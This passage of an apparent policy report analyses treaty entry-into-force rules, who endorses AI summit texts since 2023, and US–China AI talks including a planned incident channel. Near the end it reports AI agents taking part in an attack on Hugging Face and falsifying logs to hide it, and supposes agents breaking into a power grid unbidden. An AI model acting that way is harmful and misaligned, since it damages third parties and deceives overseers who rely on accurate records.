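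Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a clause that would bind India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states then thought to have nuclear weapons or to be close to having them. India objected strongly. Jawaharlal Nehru had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but by 1996 his successors argued that the treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm by any date and let them keep improving their weapons without explosions. They also said that no treaty could set conditions involving India without its consent. The conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The clause India had objected to still allowed it to stop the treaty from taking effect. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

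Thirty years later, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that is preparing to verify the ban. Tonga became the 179th in July 2026. The treaty still cannot take effect, because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. These include China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed.

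The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds in favour. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains the revocation as a step to put Russia on the same footing as the United States. Russia's foreign ministry still says it wants the treaty to enter into force and blames the United States for the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions the war in Ukraine as background. The war may well explain the timing better, since the Senate's rejection was by then 24 years old.

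A clause that requires every named state to ratify before a treaty takes effect removes the temptation to free-ride, but only if each of those states prefers the complete treaty to none. India did not in 1996, and threatening a state with the collapse of a treaty it dislikes gives it no reason to join. The test ban's members have so far followed through on the threat, leaving the treaty idle while nine states hold out. They could have agreed among themselves to go ahead without the nine, but a test ban that did not bind the United States, Russia or China would have been worth little.

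States have also obtained some of the benefits of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without its being in force. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, counts nuclear tests on 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. The treaty is not the only reason for the decline, as the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. But its monitoring network is more than 90% complete, and Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still operates the 32 of the network's 337 facilities that are on Russian territory. Nobody can request an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, although about 250 experts were practising for such inspections in Namibia that autumn.

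The restraint on nuclear testing may not last. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he intended to resume American tests. He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any new test could set off others (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

### Kyoto, Paris and shares of emissions

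The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set a threshold for entry into force instead of naming states that had to ratify. It required 55 ratifications, including those of industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Under such a rule, any state or group of states with more than 45% of the total can prevent entry into force by not ratifying.

The United States had 36.1%, so it could not block the protocol alone. When George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries still had 63.9% between them. Without Russia's 17.4%, they would have had only 46.5%, so the American withdrawal gave Russia an unintended veto. Japan, with 8.5%, also had a veto as long as Australia, with 2.1%, stayed out.

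Russia used its position well. Late in 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. It ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia gave up little. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen roughly a third below that as Soviet industry collapsed.

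The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted greenhouse gases from the whole world, which made each country's share smaller. China had about 20.1%, the United States 17.9% and Russia 7.5%, so even those three refusing together could only just have blocked it. The agreement took effect in less than 11 months. The rule was probably only part of the reason, because each country also chose its own target, which made joining easy.

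A threshold of this kind protects members only when a treaty first takes effect. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. States that fear being bound while a rival is not would also need a clause that releases them if the rival withdraws.

The measure used to set an AI treaty's ratification threshold would decide which states had a veto. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. If a treaty needed ratification by states with 55% of the world's data centres, the United States could block it alone. Counting data centres is a crude measure because a small site counts the same as a giant one, and governments would surely argue over a better one.

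### Protection and vetoes

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Any of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto (1997) | 55, with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | Russia, once the United States had left | In force after about seven years |
| Paris (2015) | 55, with 55% of world emissions | No single state | In force within a year |
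| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Five, three of them from member states | No single state | Not in force after two years |

If a treaty names the important states and takes effect only once they have all ratified it, none of them has to accept a limit while another stays free. But this also gives each one a veto, and the risk that at least one won't ratify rises quickly with the length of the list. If each of 44 states independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is only about 41%. With three states, each only 90% likely to ratify, it is about 73%.

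A short list of required ratifiers is even less likely to block a treaty if every state on it wants the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had led the negotiations, and by 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, although China, France and India had not joined. For a treaty limiting frontier AI, the list would almost certainly have to include the United States and China, so whether each of them wanted the treaty would matter far more than how many other states signed.

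### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the declarations from AI summits, it will legally bind its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

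The convention needs very few ratifications to take effect. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that five signatories must ratify it, including three member states, and that it then takes effect after three months and the rest of the calendar month. It is still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified at the beginning of December, the convention could not have bound anyone before April 2027.

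The Union counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because it is not one. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet claims that the signatories include all members of the G7, which is true only if the Union's signature also counts for France, Germany and Italy. If the Union's countries continue to let it act for them, the three ratifications will have to come from the council's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The low threshold prevents any single country from blocking the treaty, but it does not make parliaments ratify faster. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a conference in Zurich to discuss Switzerland's path towards ratification, so even a keen supporter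 had not finished after two years.

It also means that the convention could take effect with very little reach. The Union's ratification and those of Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough. The United States signed in 2024 under Joe Biden but has not ratified, and neither have Britain, Canada or Japan. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists 11 countries outside the Council of Europe as having helped to draft the text. Six of them have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory, and no African country has signed.

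China did not take part in the drafting. States that were not involved can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of its parties. Because the convention needs few ratifications to enter into force, the first states to ratify will have a say in whether China or India is let in.

None of this is necessarily a mistake for a human rights treaty. A government that stops its own police from misusing AI protects its citizens whatever other countries do, so it has little reason to wait for them. The convention also lets its parties differ in how they deal with companies, much as in Gilligan's model. The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private firms, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence or limit how powerful a system anyone may build. A treaty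 with such a limit could hardly start with five ratifications, because its first members would hold back while the leading developers carried on.

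## Who has attended and signed at AI talks since 2023

Most international texts on AI, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, need no ratification, so governments have joined far more of them. Governments have also publicly refused many of these texts by attending a summit without signing the text.

### The main talks

In this table, "yes" means that a government endorsed the main text.

| Talks | Convenor and who could join | Attending | Endorsing | US | China | Britain | India |
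|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands; by invitation, without Russia | No firm figure | Over 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US declaration on military AI, from February 2023 | United States; states willing to endorse | No summit | 58 by late 2024 | Author | No | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima process, from May 2023 | Japan; the G7, later a wider group of supporters | G7 and EU | G7 and EU | Yes | Outside | Yes | Outside the G7 |
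| AI summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain; by invitation | 28 and EU | 28 and EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain; by invitation | About 30 | 27 and EU (ministers); 10 and EU (leaders) | Both | Neither | Both | Ministers' text |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts; by invitation | About 90 | Over 60 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
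| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | United States; governments with an institute or similar office | 9 and EU | 9 and EU | Member | Outside | Member | Not a founder |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India; by invitation | About 100 | About 60 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain; by invitation | 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No | Yes | No |
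| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India; by invitation | About 100 | Dozens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | UN General Assembly; all 193 members | 163 | No text | Officials spoke | Ambassador spoke | No text | No text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China; states willing to sign its treaty | No firm figure | 29, later 38 | Outside | Founder | Outside | Not named as a member |
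| Conventional weapons review, November 2026 | 128 parties to the convention | No firm figure | By consensus | Did not block | Did not block | Did not block | Did not block |

The Bletchley Declaration names its 28 countries, and Spain has published a list for A Coruña, so anyone can count them. The attendance figures for Paris and New Delhi are less certain because they are rounded and may include countries represented only by companies or researchers.

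Attendance counts for the same meeting can also differ. The United Nations, which organised the Global Dialogue, reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants. The European Union's diplomatic service reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) states that all 193 member states attended, but 193 is the number invited. The organiser's figure is probably the best of the three.

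### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

Britain kept the guest list for the first summit on frontier AI short, and the hard decision was whether to include China. In September 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He argued that the government could not protect the public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading countries in the field.

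Britain confirmed that it had invited China to its AI summit shortly after newspapers reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. In late October 2023 Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Rishi Sunak's party, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She thought that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep any agreement made at the summit. Sunak replied in a speech that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

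Cleverly and Sunak based admission on capacity, while Truss wanted it based on trust. The government ended up using both criteria. Before the summit, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said that China might not be suited to some sessions, in which like-minded countries would work together. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke in the opening session, and China joined the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, met the leading AI companies and agreed on plans to test new models before release.

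The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, and eight of the ten were founding members of the network of safety institutes. So China was admitted to the meeting that produced a general declaration, but was not part of the group that later did most of the technical work.

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, China endorsed a text that treated catastrophic risk from AI as a shared concern. It also nominated an expert to the international panel advising on the scientific report that the summit commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This did not commit China to later texts. At Seoul, a Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session but signed nothing, although the Beijing company Zhipu AI joined 15 other developers in a set of voluntary safety commitments. China then signed the summit texts in Paris and New Delhi.

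It is hard to say how much of this depended on the invitation. Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley, so China was already planning to take part in AI diplomacy on some terms. Truss's prediction is also hard to test, because the declaration contained little more than a promise to keep cooperating, which a government could hardly break. But the fear that China's presence would prevent any agreement turned out to be wrong.

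### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

Most governments could not accept or refuse the Bletchley text because Britain had not invited them. The best-known measure of this exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, a panel of experts that the secretary-general appointed in October 2023. The panel looked at seven prominent AI initiatives and counted seven countries that were parties to all of them and 118 that were parties to none. The remaining 68 of the UN's 193 members were parties to some.

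The panel chose seven initiatives from outside the United Nations and checked which member states were party to each. The seven were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich democracies); the G20's AI principles, also from 2019; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention; a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; the Bletchley Declaration; and the Seoul ministers' statement. China was a party to two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

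The choice of initiatives partly determined the result. Only the G7's seven members could be party to a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have been party to all seven initiatives, however open the other six were. The panel's count shows that every G7 member had joined those six. The term "party" also covered different levels of participation, such as helping to draft a convention and endorsing a declaration.

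The figure of 118 is more informative, but it too depends on the sample. The panel explained in a footnote that it had excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. UNESCO's entire membership has adopted the recommendation, so including it would have reduced the 118 almost to zero. The panel had a good reason to exclude it, because it wanted to know who took part in talks that were not open to everybody. But the panel was also recommending a new UN dialogue on AI, and the sample made the need for one look greater. The sample also left out the military AI summits, the US declaration on military AI, regional agreements and China's own initiative.

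If the Paris statement were added to the sample, the number of countries party to every initiative would fall from seven to five, because the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In July 2026, 163 delegations attended the talks in Geneva, so about 30 UN members stayed away. Even if all of those were among the 118 countries that had been party to none of the sampled initiatives, at least 88 of the 118 have now attended an international meeting on governing AI.

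### A meeting with nothing to sign

The Global Dialogue had no text for those 88 countries to shape. The General Assembly created it by consensus resolution in August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, says that only the United States pushed back when the dialogue was formally launched the next month. The United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador spoke about gaps between countries in access to AI.

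The organisers made the Dialogue easy to join. Each session ends with a summary that the two co-chairs write on their own authority. The United Nations says this format was chosen so that every country can take part on an equal footing. It also gave governments less reason to fear that attending would commit them to anything. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended the first session, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. The co-chairs reported "emerging convergence" in four areas, including the value of human rights and the need for countries to build their own capacity.

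Under this design, nobody can tell which governments agree with the summary. The Dialogue may also be short-lived. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, but participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate currently covers no meetings after that.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included ministers or senior officials from Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Belarus,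 Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service.

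Signing the treaty makes a country a member of an organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The treaty does not appear to limit what members may do with AI. The ministry said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for Global South countries, so many members probably joined to get help. Togo, Sudan and Dominica had been party to none of the seven initiatives in the UN panel's sample.

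Attendance at Chinese events is a poorer guide to support for the organisation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, drew official representatives from "102 countries and international organizations". That total counts international organisations as well as states, and attending a large trade and research fair does not commit a government to anything.

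The United States has also gathered signatures through Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. At the summit, 34 other nations joined the United States in a statement on promoting AI. States can join both the American and Chinese groupings. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's treaty in July. Georgia and Pakistan signed the treaty and also endorsed the military AI text that China had refused in A Coruña.

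### Fewer signatures at A Coruña

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, ended with a declaration that more than 50 countries endorsed. More than 60 endorsed the declaration from the second, in Seoul. At the third, in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the resulting text on 5 February 2026.

Late endorsements narrowed the gap with Seoul. A commentary from a Singapore institute counted 40 endorsements by late February (RSIS, 2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list that Spain updates, has 45 names, about a quarter fewer than the Seoul total. The declaration was also the first text in the series that neither the United States nor China endorsed. The United States had signed both earlier texts, and China only the one in The Hague.

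Several delegates at the summit told Reuters that tense relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Their hesitation had little to do with AI, since they were unsure how those relations would look in a few months.

The Spanish list partly supports this. Five European Union members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had more reason than most to avoid a text that the United States had refused. But Finland, which has a much longer border with Russia, signed.

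Another explanation is that the text set out more for states to do. In the declaration, REAIM (2026), the endorsing states wrote that it was time "to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles in the two earlier documents. There were 20 principles, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn's reprint of the Reuters report. They covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Some governments were uneasy about endorsing policies this concrete, even though the text was not binding. But the burden seems light, since states were to share information on how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security", and any government could decide for itself what that excluded.

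The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Schelling's whaling case is similar, in that restraint by some achieves little if others carry on without limit. The dilemma could explain why a government would hesitate to sign after the two largest military powers had declined.

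The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence is too limited to rank them. The delegates' account concerns the hesitant states and does not explain the American and Chinese refusals. American policy had changed with the government since the Seoul summit, while China kept the position it had taken there. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any further one would have to do more than produce another document.

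### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have been discussing whether to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control, for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and India, and they decide by consensus.

The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reported that Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions at the November review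 conference, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters, and that delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning on the last night.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that only a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

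A large majority got less than it asked for because each party to the convention has a veto. Some former military officials and observers have suggested moving the negotiations to a forum where a majority could agree on a treaty. The states most likely to stay out of such a treaty would include some that make the weapons.

### Whether softer texts attract more signatures

Diplomats often weaken a text to get more countries to sign it, and some of the record suggests that this works. The clearest comparison is from February 2026, when the United States and China both refused the military text in A Coruña on 5 February and both endorsed the New Delhi declaration on 21 February. Dozens of countries joined them in calling for secure and trustworthy AI, with no binding steps, according to AFP's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). In September, G20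 ministers, including those of the United States, China, Britain and India, agreed by consensus on another mild text about innovation and workforce training, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

But the New Delhi text covered AI in general and the A Coruña text covered its military use, so the subject may have mattered as much as the wording. Soft wording can also put governments off. The Paris statement was as soft as any, and the British government refused to sign it partly for that reason, saying that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

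The invitation list also has a large effect on how many states sign. All 28 countries at Bletchley endorsed the declaration. About two-thirds of those at the Seoul military summit endorsed its text, and 41% of those in A Coruña did so on the day. A host that invites a few governments can choose ones that are likely to agree and settle the text with them beforehand. At the Seoul AI summit, the ministers' statement was more specific than the leaders' declaration and included plans to identify thresholds for severe risks. Yet 27 countries signed the statement and ten signed the declaration, because the leaders' session had fewer guests.

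Legal form is a poor measure of how demanding a text is. China's organisation is based on a treaty, the most binding legal form, yet it attracted 38 members because it seems to offer more than it requires. That fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding that aid is associated with much higher membership in environmental treaties. The 163 states that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons endorsed a demanding goal, but in a resolution that did not bind them.

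Soft wording seems to have helped get the United States and China to sign the same text, but the total number of signatures depends more on whom the host invites and what signatories receive.

### Whether the most capable states sign least

In 2024, 118 countries had joined none of the initiatives, and almost all of them had little AI capacity. The United States and China are invited to nearly all the talks, so they have had more chances to sign than most countries.

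A fairer test is to look only at what governments did at the summits they attended. Seven summits, four on AI in general and three on military AI, produced a text that attending governments could sign. If the ministers' statement is counted as the Seoul text, Britain signed six of the seven, the United States five, and China and India four each. India has far less frontier AI capacity than China but signed no more often. It endorsed all four general texts and none of the military ones, which suggests that its objections are specific to military AI.

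The American record is even harder to explain by capacity. The United States signed all four summit texts on offer under Joe Biden, but has signed one of three since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It led in AI throughout, so the change of government explains the difference much better than capacity does. Seven texts are a small sample, and one more summit could change the order.

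Both powers are also keen to sign texts they write themselves. The United States collected 58 endorsements for its own declaration on military AI and has since built up Pax Silica, while China has its new organisation. They may refuse other texts as much because of who controls them as because of what they contain. That would fit a fear of entanglement, since a government that drafts the first document has more control over what follows.

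### Compliance and influence

On 20 February 2026, the head of the United States delegation told the New Delhi summit that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States could still endorse the New Delhi declaration the next day because the declaration did not require it to do anything.

For the same reason, nobody can use these lists to measure compliance. None of the summit declarations provides for inspectors, and most do not require governments to report. The Hiroshima process comes closest, with a framework for companies to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in their June summit texts, as Tanner and colleagues observe. A state may also follow a principle without signing it. The United States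 refused to sign the A Coruña text, but its defence department has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and Trump ordered an update to it in June. Whether American forces keep humans responsible for such weapons depends on that directive and how commanders apply it, which the A Coruña list does little to affect.

Signature counts also don't show how much computing power the signatories have. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Neither is on the A Coruña list, so the 45 countries that are can have no more than about a tenth between them.

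Influence is harder still to judge from a list. The ten countries that met the companies on the second day at Bletchley probably did more to shape how developers test their models than the other 18 signatories. In Geneva, Russia's procedural objections helped stop a conference from even reviewing how well states had carried out the existing weapons convention, but Russia was still among the states that accepted the outcome by consensus.

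## Talks between the United States and China on frontier AI

The United States and China both endorsed only three of the seven summit texts, but since 2024 they have talked directly to each other about AI. Because the two countries have far more computing power than any other, an agreement on frontier AI depends more on these talks than on any summit. The talks are also easier to interpret, because neither government can blame a third country for what is missing from the resulting texts.

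### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials held the talks only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

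On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. It was new for China, but the United States had already made it in 2022 with Britain and France. It required very little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide on nuclear war. They did not agree on a way to check it. Checking would have required letting foreigners study the systems that carry nuclear orders.

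### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks and new bodies for trade and investment among the combined results of the May and September meetings. The wording the two governments have published dates from September.

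On 20 September, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva, but officials in charge of tariffs led these, which made AI one item in a larger economic negotiation.

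The presidents then agreed in Washington to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House published its account late on 25 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
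|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Meet on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry's text did not. The governments seem to mean AI in general, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, now writes "SI" and tells readers that this is commonly called AI.

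The differences were larger after Shenzhen. Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control at all times, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

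In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. Armies make thousands of small decisions a day, so a rule for all of them would be far stricter than a rule for launching an operation. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring human "control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

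Neither government put the military agreement in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent may have been describing a real agreement, or he may have read one into a general remark by Xi. China contradicted Trump about nuclear talks in 2019 and 2025 but does not appear to have contradicted Bessent, which is some evidence that his account was roughly right.

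### Whether the November round took place

Before the September summit, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks such as out-of-control agents (programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision). The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報) reported his remarks in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, later wrote that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, but it quoted no official giving that date, and other outlets do not seem to have repeated it. On 24 November, a caption to a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

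By early December neither government appears to have announced that a separate round of AI talks had taken place, or who attended. The talks may have been held in private, but the Chinese commerce ministry would probably have announced them, as it had the September dialogue on AI. On 25 November it also announced that a new working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on the two previous days, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

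The governments may instead count the presidents' meeting as the November exchange. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for about an hour, with an agenda that included trade, farm exports and Iran, so they are unlikely to have compared ways of testing models. If this was the promised exchange, its technical part is still to come.

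A person involved on the Chinese side said the September talks were so rushed that specific questions would have to wait until November, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. 华尔街见闻 reprinted the post as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

### How the incident channel might work

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without being told to, Washington would need to assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks it is unclear how Washington could do so. The channel would give officials from the two countries a direct line, which might help.

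Before the United States and China could report serious AI incidents to each other, both would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report such incidents to their own government, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and he thinks they would need technical staff to do this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the presidents quickly.

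The United States and China have not announced what counts as an incident. Triolo suggests counting unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian asks for agreed definitions, and for rules on how quickly a government must report an incident, what it must share and what happens if it fails to do so.

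Those last demands are surprising, since China has refused to bind itself to notify the United States of missile tests. Yuyuan Tantian is not the Chinese government, which may not share its view. The two duties would also affect China differently. Notice of a missile test reveals something about Chinese forces, while the best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved American systems, so a strict duty to report AI incidents would at first give China more information than it gave away.

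Even a prompt report might not be believed. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident, so the other side would want technical records as proof. Those records might reveal how the system works or where the reporting government's own defences are weak, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman found with inspections. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The records may also be wrong, and an honest government could pass them on without knowing it. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

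### How far the two governments have gone

| Date | Step | Level of participation |
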